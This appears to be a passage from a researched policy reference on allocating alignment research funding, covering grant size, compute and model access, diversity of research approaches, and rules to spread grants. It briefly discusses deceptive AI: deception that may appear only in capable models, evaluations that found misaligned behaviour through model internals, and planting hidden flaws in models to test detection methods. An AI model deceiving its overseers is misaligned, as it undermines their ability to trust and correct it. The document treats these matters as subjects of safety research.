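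Differences in ability also favour unequal grants. If one of two laboratories produces twice as much as the other from the same money, and neither has a fixed cost, total output from £1 million is highest when the better laboratory gets 80%. Output is then 2.24, compared with 2.12 for an equal split. But if the funder gives 80% to the wrong laboratory, output falls to 1.79. The funder therefore has to identify the better laboratory about three times in four to do better on average than an equal split, which is hard when reviewers are poor at ranking strong proposals.

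### Grants and papers in Canada

The largest of the Canadian studies suggests that returns diminish, but how fast they do so depends on a few unusual researchers. Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, compared the grants of 12,720 Quebec researchers from 1998 to 2012 with their papers from 2000 to 2013. They assumed that output rises with funding raised to some power β, so that

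ln Q = ln α + β ln K

where K is yearly funding and α is a constant. Returns diminish if β is below 1. The square-root example has a β of 0.5, which means that doubling the money raises output by 41%. Their estimates of β imply these increases when funding doubles:

| Field | Papers, all researchers | Papers, without outliers | Top-cited papers, all researchers | Top-cited papers, without outliers |
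|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 19% | 32% | 18% | 56% |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 25% | 90% | 18% | 133% |
| Social sciences | 14% | 56% | 6% | 30% |

Without the outliers, the number of papers in natural sciences and engineering rises almost in proportion to funding, and the number of top-cited papers rises faster than funding. This field is the closest to AI, so the claim in the study's title is too strong to apply to alignment.

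The outliers matter, however, because they include the 20 best-funded researchers in each field, the people concentration benefits. In natural sciences and engineering, those 20 received on average 40 times as much money as the others and published five times as much, and their papers were cited slightly less than average for their subjects. Mongeon and colleagues found that many of them were deans and heads of department. Some may have lent their names to applications while colleagues did the research.

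The study also leaves out most spending on major equipment, because a separate Canadian foundation pays for it. It therefore provides little evidence on whether large grants are worthwhile when a laboratory has to buy its own equipment.

In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) studied 374 Canadian researchers in animal biology, chemistry and ecology, and found that funding explained only 3% to 28% of the variation in their output. Returns diminished on most measures, but citations in chemistry rose about in proportion to funding.

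They also compared one researcher with two others who each had half as much money. A researcher with twice the average grant could expect their best paper to get 58% more citations than the best paper of someone with an average grant. But two researchers have two chances of writing an outstanding paper, and one often does much better than the other. On average, the better-funded researcher's best paper got 14% fewer citations than the pair's best paper. The pair also wrote 20% more papers that were highly cited.

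Researchers whose grants grew did not publish more as a result. Lasting differences in talent cannot explain this finding, because it compares researchers with their own past. However, all the grants were small compared with American medical grants, and nobody in the sample went from a few GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, to a few hundred.

### What other studies add

Of the 19 studies of grant size that Aagaard and colleagues reviewed, 17 found that larger grants brought no benefit, did harm, or brought less benefit per dollar above some threshold. The other two found positive effects but did not look for a threshold. Some of the 17, however, do not show diminishing returns. One compared two groups of American heart and lung grants, with median sizes of $1.03 million and $1.87 million, and found about the same citation impact per dollar, which is consistent with constant returns.

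The thresholds also varied widely. One study found that output fell once a laboratory had about $750,000, while another found diminishing returns only for grants above about $4.5 million. Nearly half of the 92 papers covered medicine. Aagaard and colleagues concluded that grants can be too small as well as too large.

The minimum useful size for a research group seems fairly modest. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* (Bloch, Schneider and Sinkjær, 2016) reports that earlier studies put the critical mass at about five to eight people, with no conclusive evidence that bigger groups do better. At £45,000 per person per year, a group of that size costs £450,000 to £720,000 over two years. The average Alignment Project grant is at the bottom of that range. A university group can combine several grants, but a new organisation may have only one.

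The results for whole institutions are mixed. *Higher-order rich-club phenomenon in collaborative research grant networks* (Nakajima, Shudo and Masuda, 2022) analysed 7,026 NSF grants shared between universities. Universities with about 100 or more of these awards had less citation impact per dollar than the rest. But when universities with more than 159 awards worked only with one another, their joint grants did 15% better than those universities' average.

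This could mean that strong colleagues make each other more productive, or that leading universities save their best ideas for joint projects. Among the few universities with more than 299 awards, joint grants did 30% worse than expected. Nakajima and colleagues also excluded every grant that led to fewer than five papers, which removed about half of the original 14,081 grants and probably most of the failures.

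### Who pays the professor

Small grants can look efficient because someone else pays the fixed costs. Suppose a university pays a professor £100,000 a year, and the professor writes four papers with a £20,000 grant or six with an £80,000 grant. If we count only the grant, each paper costs £5,000 with the smaller grant and £13,300 with the larger, so returns seem to diminish sharply. If we also count the salary, each paper costs £30,000 with either grant.

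Fortin and Currie counted all of a researcher's papers, regardless of who funded them, so this effect could be large in their results. An independent alignment group has to pay its staff from its grants, so the Canadian results are a poor guide to how small those grants can be.

Well-funded researchers also differ from others to begin with. A simple comparison overestimates the effect of their grants if they were already better researchers, and underestimates it if they work in expensive subjects or spend their time running departments.

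Citations make the comparison harder still, because they miss the students a laboratory trains, the software it shares and the mistakes it prevents, and because famous researchers get some citations for being famous. Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023), in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, instead assessed Japanese grants in medicine and the life sciences by counting how often researchers' papers used keywords that were about to become much more common. Researchers with larger grants used more of these keywords, but the smallest grants, under 5 million yen a year, produced the most per yen. This result agrees with most citation studies, but it also leaves out part of the cost, because Japanese grants do not pay the lead researcher's salary.

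Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, used a survey rather than measured output to estimate how productive professors believe they are. They asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research money, assuming that those willing to give up more expected to accomplish more with it. Even after adjusting for field and other characteristics, believed productivity was about 30 times as high at the 90th percentile as at the 10th.

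The researchers then calculated who should get the money to maximise total output. In their model, reallocating the same budget raised output by about 160%. Funding remained about as unequal as before but went to different people. They treat this gain as an upper limit because it relies on hypothetical choices and on professors' opinions of themselves. If they are even roughly right, choosing the right recipients matters more than how concentrated the grants are. Past grants, publications and citations were little help in identifying those recipients. Professors with more of them tended to have slightly more money than the model recommended.

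### What alignment work costs

The minimum cost of an alignment project ranges from one person's salary to more than any public programme could pay.

| Kind of work | What a team needs besides salaries |
|---|---|
| Theory, such as a mathematical model of incentives | Almost nothing |
| Questioning a company's model through its public interface | Credits to pay for the queries |
| Experiments on small downloadable models | One to eight GPUs |
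| Retraining large downloadable models | From a dozen GPUs to a large cluster |
| Examining a leading company's model from the inside | The company's permission, and often its computers |
| Training a new leading model | A very large company's budget |

Most academics can do the first three but not the rest. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The gap between universities is growing too. In the latest year of data, spending at the 90th percentile of American computing departments with doctoral programmes rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 25th percentile hardly changed.

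Four GPUs are enough for many experiments. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits easily on four GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Retraining all the parameters by the usual method takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes, which requires at least 14 such GPUs. Researchers can use fewer by adjusting only a small part of the model.

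Published research also suggests that influential work can be done with modest computing power. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from leading conferences on language processing. Among the 2025 papers that reported how many GPUs they used, 36% used one or two and only 12% used nine or more. Between 2020 and 2023, the 20% of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84% to 90% of the computing power but only 27% to 32% of the citations.

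Ten times the computing power was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation rank. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) likewise found, in a sample of 6,517 papers, that those with more computing power had more citations.

These studies cannot show what happens below the minimum, because teams that could not afford their experiments had no results to publish. They also count any popular paper as a success. In alignment, a cheap experiment on a small model might earn many citations even if its results don't hold for larger models. If a certain kind of deception appears only in the most capable models, teams with four GPUs each could miss it, no matter how many of them there were.

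### Access that money cannot buy

Researchers also need permission to study a company's model, whatever the size of their project, and a grant may not be enough to get it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes "black-box" access, which lets outsiders send the model questions and read its answers, from "white-box" access, which also lets them see its parameters and internal calculations. Outsiders often get only black-box access, and the developer decides whether they get more.

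Access to models and computing affects what researchers can find. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) cites experiments in which people who could alter a model's internals found dangerous abilities or misaligned behaviour that questioning the model had not revealed. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns that groups without industrial-scale computing may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about their best models.

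A company that grants deeper access to its models has to vet each team, sign a contract and protect its secrets. This gives it a reason to work with a few partners it already trusts, even if a government spreads its grants widely. Companies could reduce this work by letting researchers run experiments through an interface that keeps the model's parameters on the company's servers. Once the interface exists, adding another team should take fairly little extra work.

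Shared computing can reduce the minimum in a similar way. Suppose a funder has £10 million and each experiment costs at least £700,000, mostly for computing. By the square-root formula, 14 equal grants produce 11.8. If the funder instead spends £3 million on a shared cluster, and this cuts the minimum to £100,000, the other £7 million pays for 70 teams, which together produce 22.1. The funder has concentrated its spending on equipment while spreading the rest across more teams. This works only if the cluster is big enough that 70 teams are not always waiting for it.

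The Alignment Project has tried something like this with Amazon's cloud credits. The UK government's highest figure for the credits is £5 million, or about £83,000 for each of the 60 projects. If a GPU costs £3 an hour, that would run eight GPUs, twice as many as a typical academic can use, for nearly five months. The UK AI Security Institute also offers credits for querying companies' models.

Free computing does not necessarily reach poorer universities, though. Allen and Taufer report that America's top research universities had about 71% of the users and three quarters of the computing time on NSF's shared systems from 2014 to 2023. This may reflect demand, since those universities employ many of the people who need such systems. But users also need to know how to apply and how to run their programs on a large cluster.

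The evidence favours many modest grants for theory and small experiments, which can be done with little funding. OpenAI described its contribution to the Alignment Project as support for independent research and "conceptual approaches that can be pursued outside of frontier labs". For experiments on the largest models, small grants would mostly be wasted without shared computing or model access. A programme that sets the same grant size for both kinds of work will waste money on one of them.

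### How anyone would know

Alignment researchers have no agreed measure of success comparable to counting recovered patients in medicine, partly because the most important test of a method is whether it works on models that do not exist yet. Citation counts favour topics that many people already study. Paper counts could also mislead, because an experiment that proves a popular safety check unreliable could be worth more than ten papers that improve it slightly. Use by AI companies might be a better measure, but a company may adopt a check because it is cheap and ignore a discovery that would delay a product.

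Some kinds of work allow a fairer test. One team can train models with hidden flaws and ask others, who do not know what the flaws are, to find them. The funder can then compare how many flaws each method catches, how often it raises false alarms and what it costs. A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises on its own, however. Researchers with a theory about how models change as they get larger can publish predictions before a new model comes out. Mathematicians can check a proof, but the proof does not show whether its assumptions describe a real AI system.

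Even with a good measure of research quality, comparing the Alignment Project's £50,000 grants with its £1 million grants would be a poor way to find the best grant size. The large grants probably fund more experiments and the small ones more theory, so a difference in quality could be due to the type of research rather than the size of the grant.

A funder could learn more by giving extra money to a randomly chosen half of its approved projects and asking judges who don't know which ones got it to assess the results. With 60 projects, such a trial would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for a study of this kind. Several funders would have to pool their projects to detect a smaller difference.

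## Whether concentration narrows the range of approaches

A funder could choose the ideal size for every grant and still fund 60 good projects that all test the same idea, and all 60 would fail if that idea were wrong. Diversity of approaches means the number of different ideas researchers are pursuing and how evenly they spread their effort across them. The alignment grants made so far show that having fewer institutions does not always mean having fewer ideas.

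### One university, three ideas

The Alignment Project's three known grants to Stanford fund quite different work, from a mathematical model of misalignment to the data needed to learn people's preferences. Their Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration, is 1 by institution, the highest possible, but only one third by approach, the lowest possible for three projects.

ARIA's theory grants show the opposite pattern. Their index by lead organisation is 0.066, equivalent to about 15 equal recipients. But if the nine projects whose titles refer to category theory or its tools count as one approach and every other project as a separate one, the index across approaches is

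H = (9² + 13 × 1²) ÷ 22² = 94 ÷ 484 = 0.19

This is equivalent to about five equal approaches. The figure depends on how one groups the approaches, and a category theorist might well see nine different ideas.

Diversity of people is also distinct from diversity of institutions. The economists at Yale and MIT brought methods that few alignment researchers used, without adding a new kind of institution. A new non-profit whose staff all came from one company's safety team would add an institution but probably few new ideas.

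### Four teams and two approaches

Philosophers of science have a standard argument for spreading effort. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists choosing between two methods for finding a molecule's structure. They all agree on which method is more promising, so they all use it. If it doesn't work for this molecule, nobody finds the answer. Each chemist made a sensible choice, but the group would have done better if a few had tried the other method.

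Suppose four alignment teams can work on approach A or approach B. With n teams, the chances of success are

A: 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

B: 0.3 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

A's chance of working never exceeds 60%, and B's never exceeds 30%, no matter how many teams join. Each new team closes half of the remaining gap to that limit, so the first team on an approach adds the most. If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 minus the chance that both fail. With three teams on A and one on B, that is 1 − 0.475 × 0.85, or 59.6%.

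| Teams on A | Teams on B | A works | B works | At least one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 56.3% | 0% | 56.3% |
| 3 | 1 | 52.5% | 15.0% | 59.6% |
| 2 | 2 | 45.0% | 22.5% | 57.4% |
| 1 | 3 | 30.0% | 26.3% | 48.4% |
| 0 | 4 | 0% | 28.1% | 28.1% |

The fourth team adds less than four percentage points to A's chance of success, but moving it to B raises B's chance from zero to 15%. Moving a second team as well lowers A's chance by more than it raises B's.

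Splitting teams between the two approaches helps more when there are more teams. With two teams, both should work on A. With ten, the best split is six on A and four on B, which gives a 70.6% chance of success, compared with 59.9% if all ten work on A. Splitting also depends on B being good enough. With four teams, all should work on A if B's maximum chance of success is below about 16%.

The benefit of splitting teams also depends on the approaches failing for different reasons. Suppose A works only if an assumption about AI models is true, which has a 60% chance. B needs the same assumption, and works only half the time even if it is true. Their maximum chances are still 60% and 30%, but splitting the teams three to one now gives a 54.4% chance of success, which is worse than putting all four on A.

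The range of approaches matters for alignment because many techniques share assumptions. Arb Research groups together several ways of adjusting a model's behaviour, whether during its initial training, afterwards or through its instructions. One assumption it lists for this group is that deceiving people is hard for a model without practice. If that is false, several techniques that look different could fail at once.

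### Who would choose the worse approach?

Kitcher answered that ambition can lead people to try the less promising method. Suppose there is a prize for succeeding with each approach, and every team working on that approach is equally likely to win it. When all four teams work on A, each has a 14.1% chance of a prize. A team that moves to B alone has a 15% chance, so one of them has a reason to move. After that, no team gains by switching, and the teams have reached the best split without anyone planning it.

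Strevens (2003) used similar reasoning in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* to explain why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. If making the same discovery again adds little, society has no reason to reward it, so researchers have an incentive to avoid crowded methods.

These conclusions are fragile. According to the philosopher Michael Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions of the models and got qualitatively different behaviour. One doubtful assumption is that researchers know how many others are using each method. *Novelty versus Replicability* objects that the defence of the priority rule assumes findings will replicate.

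Kitcher also assumed that everyone can recognise a correct answer. In alignment, a method may pass every test on today's models but fail on a later one. Teams working on A could announce success too soon, and funders might then stop paying for B.

### Learning too much from each other

Even researchers who start with different opinions may not keep them for long. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* gives an example in which four medical researchers put the chance that a new treatment beats the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only the last two think it is probably better, so only they test it. The new treatment is better, but both get unlucky results that point slightly the other way, which would happen 16% of the time. When all four share their results, even the most optimistic researcher drops to 46%. They all return to the old treatment, so none of them learns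 that the new one is better. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, she would have dropped only to about 56% and run another test.

Zollman then simulated groups of up to about a dozen researchers. Those who saw only their neighbours' results settled on the better method more often than those who saw everyone's, but they took much longer.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) found that sharing less helps only when the problem is very hard, so it does not follow that alignment researchers should keep their results to themselves. In Zollman's model, the better method worked 50.1% of the time and the other 50%. With six researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the advantage of sharing less practically disappeared when the better method worked 53% of the time. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success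 rates, sharing everything led to the right answer in 99.1% of simulations, after an average of 20 rounds. Sharing only with neighbours raised this to 100% but took 1,977 rounds. Collecting more data always worked better than sharing less.

A more robust result was that groups do better if their members disagree for a while before they agree. The review *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many ways of improving teamwork prolong disagreement in this way, including some that look like faults, such as reluctance to change one's mind.

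Some evidence also comes from real laboratories. The blog post *Centralization and Scientific Progress* discusses a study in which Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans compared published claims about how drugs affect genes with the results of large automated experiments. Claims from communities where the same authors appeared on many papers and used similar methods were less likely to hold up than claims from independent teams with different methods. But this finding concerns who works with whom, and a funder could give all its money to a few universities whose laboratories never collaborate.

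### When a funder chooses the projects

Most of these models let researchers choose their own work, but in practice many can only do what someone will fund. Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* adds a funder. Its model represents possible projects as points on a map, where similar projects are close together and height is the value of the results. Researchers complete a project and then try to move one step uphill. A finished project has no value left for anyone else, and a major discovery lowers the value of similar projects but creates a new hill elsewhere.

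Avin compared several funding rules over 50 simulated years, using maps of possible research projects. One rule funded only the original researchers, the most extreme form of concentration. Another imitated peer review by choosing the most valuable projects within two steps of earlier work, because reviewers could not judge anything further away. On large maps, both rules produced less valuable research than choosing applicants at random. Established researchers stayed near areas where they had already done the most valuable work, while newcomers started elsewhere. On small maps, the choice of rule mattered much less.

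The result follows partly from the model's assumption that newcomers start at random points. Real newcomers are often former students of established researchers and begin with similar projects, and Avin admits that the assumption is probably unrealistic. The model also assumes that everyone is equally able, so experience has no value. Peer review performed better in the model when reviewers could judge less familiar projects. For alignment, the model suggests that excluding newcomers does the most damage if they come from other fields, and much less if established groups trained them.

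### Outsiders and small teams

Leading scientists may keep new ideas out of a subject without meaning to. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After the deaths, their collaborators published much less in the subject and other researchers published about 8% more, compared with similar subjects whose leading scientist was still alive. These extra papers drew on different earlier work, were unusually likely to become highly cited, and often came from people who had not worked on the subject before.

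Few of the scientists who died had held posts that let them block rivals' papers or grants. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader, and a funder could not fix that just by making its panels fairer. But the study is about dominant people, so it doesn't show that a university with many grants also deters outsiders. Two professors in the same department may disagree with each other more than either disagrees with a former student across the country.

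The evidence on team size is weaker than its fame suggests. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They scored each paper by what later papers cited:

D = (a − b) ÷ (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. A score near 1 means later researchers treated the paper as a new starting point, and a score near −1 means they saw it as a continuation of earlier work. Papers by small teams had higher scores than papers by large ones.

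Critics have since found that the score depends on how people cite. A long reference list gives later authors more chances to cite one of the paper's references, which lowers the paper's score even if its idea is just as new. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli reanalysed the relationship between team size and the score with this in mind. They found that the disadvantage of larger teams was very small, and that scores rose with team size among teams of eight or more. A team in this research is the list of authors on one paper, so a university that wins ten grants can still run ten small teams.

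### Has AI research become narrower?

AI research is a useful comparison because large companies and a few universities have much influence on it. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) measured the range of topics in AI preprints, partly with the same Herfindahl index that this reference uses for grants. Diversity rose strongly after 2012, when deep learning began to grow rapidly, and levelled off from 2017. In samples of equal size, papers with a company author covered a narrower range of topics than the rest.

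Klinger and colleagues also compared the range of topics covered by 188 organisations. Those that published more usually covered more topics. After adjusting for this, the organisations with the narrowest range included MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford, as well as Google and Microsoft. This is the most direct evidence that funding elite universities might narrow a field, but the margins of error for individual organisations were wide.

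Newer studies agree that AI research has narrowed, but not on when the narrowing began. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted almost 500,000 journal and conference papers into 150 topics. The topics became more equal in size until about 2012, then less equal until the data end in 2021. So this measure shows diversity falling between 2012 and 2017, while Klinger and colleagues' preprint-based measure shows it rising. One possible reason is that few AI researchers posted preprints before 2012, so the early preprints may not represent the whole field.

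*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of pairs of papers. Computer science papers became steadily more alike between 2015 and 2025, while physics and mathematics papers did not. The paper attributes this to the growing focus on deep learning and generative AI. Some of the increase in similarity might reflect a change in writing style, since computer science papers also adopted a more uniform layout.

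A field can narrow even if nobody abandons the older topics. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that papers on large language models at one language-processing conference rose from almost none to about 445 in 2025. The number of papers on older tasks, such as correcting grammar, stayed roughly the same, so their share fell.

None of these studies shows that concentrated funding caused the narrowing. Deep learning worked much better than competing approaches, so it would have attracted researchers however funders had divided the money. Alignment researchers also have a good reason to focus on the models that companies are building. It would be more worrying if they all studied those models in the same way.

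### What the calls ask for

In the research agenda for The Alignment Project, Britain's main funding call, the UK AI Security Institute wrote that it had deliberately focused on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. The agenda includes cryptography, computational complexity, economics, learning theory and cognitive science, as well as more familiar subjects such as interpretability and control.

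Foundations and companies have sought research from a narrower set of disciplines than the British agenda covers. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research listed 21 areas, but most involved experiments on language models, such as tests for deception or methods for reading a model's internal states. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, from the same year, covers interpretability, control, oversight, robustness and the testing of models. Both overlap with part of the British agenda, but neither gives economics or complexity theory as much prominence.

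The British awards seem to reflect the call, since at least four draw on economics, game theory or physics. ARIA and the National Science Foundation also asked for mathematical proofs or exact specifications of safety, and so funded work that differs from most of what AI companies do.

AI Forge is closer to the companies' own research. Two of its three subjects are interpretability and control, and Arb Research lists Anthropic teams for both. The limit of one entry per university could therefore spread the money widely without adding much to the range of approaches.

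### Do companies and advisers steer the agenda?

In AI Forge, companies influence the agenda directly by helping to set the challenges. Their influence on the Alignment Project's agenda is less clear. OpenAI and Microsoft joined after the institute had written the agenda, so their contributions could not have shaped that round's topics. Anthropic and Amazon backed the project from the start. The agenda emphasizes theory, which one would not expect if these two companies had wanted free help with their own research, but a company might also be glad for others to pay for theory that it does not want to fund itself.

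In-kind support can influence what gets researched even if no one discusses the agenda. Amazon's cloud credits, for example, make large experiments cheaper but don't help someone proving theorems.

Companies can also change a field by choosing whom to support. Holman and Bruner (2017) used the history of medicine and a formal model to show that industry money can bias a field without corrupting any individual. If researchers already use different methods, a company can fund those whose methods tend to give results it likes. Those researchers then publish more, win more grants on merit and train more students. Holman and Bruner warn that independent funding can make this worse unless it comes with other restrictions. For example, a public funder that rewards track records may be rewarding researchers for the company money they received earlier.

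AI companies are well placed to have this kind of influence. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that company papers on generative AI had about a 9% chance of being among the most-cited 1%, compared with at most 2% for academic papers, after adjusting for topic. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), companies' safety research focuses on alignment and testing before release, and focuses less on problems that appear in use, such as bias. Some experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) worried about this commercial influence, though one also thought the AI safety community was prejudiced against traditional academic research.

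Shared advisers could narrow the field even if each gives good advice. Suppose three funders each have a 30% chance of backing an unusual approach. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 66%. If all three follow the same adviser, it is 30%. Some of the Alignment Project's advisers already have roles at other organisations in the field. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, and Buck Shlegeris's organisation, Redwood Research, works on control, one of the fund's research areas. That doesn't show that either of them changed the agenda, since control was already an established subject at the institute and several companies.

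### Can a young field be too scattered?

Spreading effort can be a mistake if an approach needs many people before it gets anywhere. Kitcher considered this case too. Suppose an approach reaches its full chance of success only with four teams, and that the chance with fewer is

p × (3x² − 2x³)

where p is the full chance and x is the number of teams divided by four. One team then achieves only 16% of the full chance, and two achieve half. With four teams on A, the chance of success is 60%. Moving one to B lowers it to 53%, and an even split lowers it to 41%. The same four teams that should have spread out in the earlier example should now stay together.

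Alignment may have this problem in some areas. The Alignment Project's 60 projects would average between five and six for each of its 11 research areas, and projects in the same area may have little in common. The two economics projects, for example, might never use each other's results. Klinger and colleagues also warn that some diversity is inertia, when researchers keep using old methods because they lack the skills or equipment for better ones. ARIA bet on category theory partly to avoid scattered work.

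Large institutions can sometimes make a field more diverse. Suppose eight teams are all working on approach A, and approach B needs four teams. No team gains by switching alone, but Kitcher pointed out that the director of a large laboratory can move a whole group at once. In this example, moving four teams to B raises the chance that at least one approach works from 60% to 72%.

A funder can also spread its first grants widely and later give more to the approaches that make progress. This would preserve early disagreement without leaving every team on its own, but it takes at least two rounds of funding, and the Alignment Project has held only one so far.

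## Rules meant to spread money more widely

A funder that wants to spread its first grants widely can ask reviewers to look beyond the usual winners, or it can adopt rules that work regardless of what reviewers prefer. The most direct rule limits how many applications one institution can submit or how many awards it can receive.

### Limits per institution

Funders commonly limit how many applications an institution can submit, and AI Forge's limit of one abstract per university is strict. NSF's X-Labs programme, which funds independent research teams, accepts two proposals per lead organisation on each topic. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF X-Labs Initiative*, researchers there must enter an internal competition about three months before NSF's deadline.

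Limiting each institution to one grant would have redistributed only four of the 20 Systemic AI Safety Grants. Oxford would have lost two of its three, and Edinburgh and King's College London one each. If these four grants had gone to institutions without one, the Herfindahl index would have fallen from 0.075 to 0.05, the minimum for 20 grants. But 14 of the 24 Russell Group universities led no project, and if four of them had received these grants, the group would still have held 70% of the total.

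Limits are also hard to introduce when they threaten powerful researchers. In May 2017, the NIH proposed capping each researcher's support at roughly three standard project grants. It estimated that the cap would affect about 6% of its grant holders and free enough money for some 1,600 new awards. Well-funded scientists objected that it would punish productive laboratories and discourage collaboration, and the agency dropped the proposal in June.

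Limiting applications has been easier. Since September 2025, the NIH has accepted at most six applications a year from any one researcher. One person had submitted more than 40 in a single round, and the agency suspected that AI tools had written some of the large batches it received. An alignment fund with a 1,200-word application form would be even easier to flood.

In alignment research, limits per institution would mostly disadvantage large universities with several good groups. They wouldn't hurt a safety non-profit with one team and one proposal, but under AI Forge's rules they wouldn't help it either, because the freed places go to other universities.

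### Money set aside for regions

In the 1970s, members of Congress worried that a few states were getting most federal research money, and in 1979 NSF started the program now called EPSCoR, the Established Program to Stimulate Competitive Research. A state is eligible if it has received no more than 0.75% of NSF's research money over five years. An equal split among the 50 states would give each 2%. About half the states qualify. In 2022, Congress directed NSF to raise the eligible states' share of its research funding to 20% by 2029.

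A 2013 National Academies review concluded that EPSCoR had strengthened research in the eligible states, but that their combined share of federal research grants had barely changed. That share might have fallen without the program, so the finding doesn't prove the money was wasted.

The British Medical Research Council's early-career awards went so often to London, Oxford and Cambridge mainly because so many applicants worked there. A regional reserve can give researchers elsewhere a reason to apply, which fairer reviewing can't do.

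For alignment, a reserve on the EPSCoR model would take money from Stanford and Berkeley, but also from Redwood Research and FAR.AI, both in Berkeley. It wouldn't necessarily reach little-known universities, since Brown and Dartmouth, both in the Ivy League, are in eligible states.

### Hiding the names

Reviewers can't favor a famous name they don't see, and an experiment with a journal paper suggests that names matter a lot. In *Nobel and Novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) asked researchers to review a finance paper that Nobel laureate Vernon Smith wrote with the little-known Sabiou Inoua. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only Inoua's.

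The largest trial with grant proposals examined race. In *An Experimental Test of the Effects of Redacting Grant Applicant Identifiers on Peer Review Outcomes*, Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021) had reviewers score 1,200 old NIH applications with and without identifying details. White applicants scored better than Black applicants with similar records. Hiding the details halved the gap, from 0.20 to 0.10 standard deviations, entirely by lowering white applicants' scores. This may have removed a bias in favor of some applicants, or the applications may have read worse with pieces missing, since the applicants had written them for reviewers who would know who they were.

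Some reviewers still guessed applicants' identities correctly, and in alignment many more would. Most specialists would recognise LawZero's plan for an AI system with no goals of its own without seeing a name. They would find it harder to tell whether an economist whose work they didn't know was at Yale or an obscure college. Hiding names might therefore reduce funding more for newcomers to the field at elite universities than for well-known alignment groups.

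Hiding applicants' names also removes information that funders want. The Alignment Project judged whether each team could carry out its plan, which is hard to do without knowing who is on the team. A funder could hide names when reviewers read the short forms and reveal them for the full proposals. The Alignment Project's form asked for a link to a profile page, so hiding names at the first stage would have taken almost no effort.

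A private foundation in Denmark hides applicants' names and uses "golden tickets", which let a single reviewer rescue a proposal that the rest of the panel dislikes. *Science* (Kratsios, 2026), a report to the president by the head of the White House science office, recommends the idea and notes that NSF has begun to try it. A proposal with scores of 10, 10, 9, 3 and 2 would fail on its average but succeed if any of the three reviewers who liked it used a ticket. A reviewer could also use a ticket on a friend's weak proposal, which is a good reason to hide the names as well.

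### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove weak proposals, and some or all of the rest enter a random draw for funding. The British Academy has used one since 2022 for its Small Research Grants, which are worth up to £10,000. Every proposal that reviewers consider good enough enters the draw. The academy has reported that the grants now go to a more ethnically diverse group of researchers and a wider range of institutions. The draw may also have encouraged different people to apply, so this before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the change came from selecting proposals at random.

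The Swiss National Science Foundation leaves much less to chance. It estimates a range of plausible ranks for each proposal, funds the proposals clearly above the funding line, rejects those clearly below it, and draws lots among those it cannot separate. These are usually few, so the draw can hardly change which universities win most of the money.

The better reviewers can rank proposals, the more a funder loses by choosing among them by lottery. NIH panels were poor at ranking strong proposals against each other, so a funder would lose little by choosing among those at random. It would lose more if the draw also included mediocre ones. Applicants seem to accept lotteries. In a survey of people who had applied for a New Zealand health research grant that uses one, 63% were in favour and 25% against.

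A lottery removes the feedback in the token model because past wins do not affect the draw, but it still favours institutions that submit many proposals. If the AI Security Institute had drawn its 20 Systemic AI Safety Grants from the 82 finalists, a university with one finalist would have had a 24% chance of a grant, and a university with ten would have had a 95% chance of at least one. A lottery without a limit on applications could therefore favour the institutions it is meant to hold back.

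The timing of a draw also matters. In the Alignment Project, a draw among the finalists would have come too late for most newcomers, because reviewers had already rejected most applicants based on their short forms. A draw held after a quick check of those forms would have taken grants from the best-known applicants of every kind, including alignment non-profits, and distributed them in proportion to the number of sound proposals. Universities would probably still have won most of the grants.

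### Paying people instead of projects

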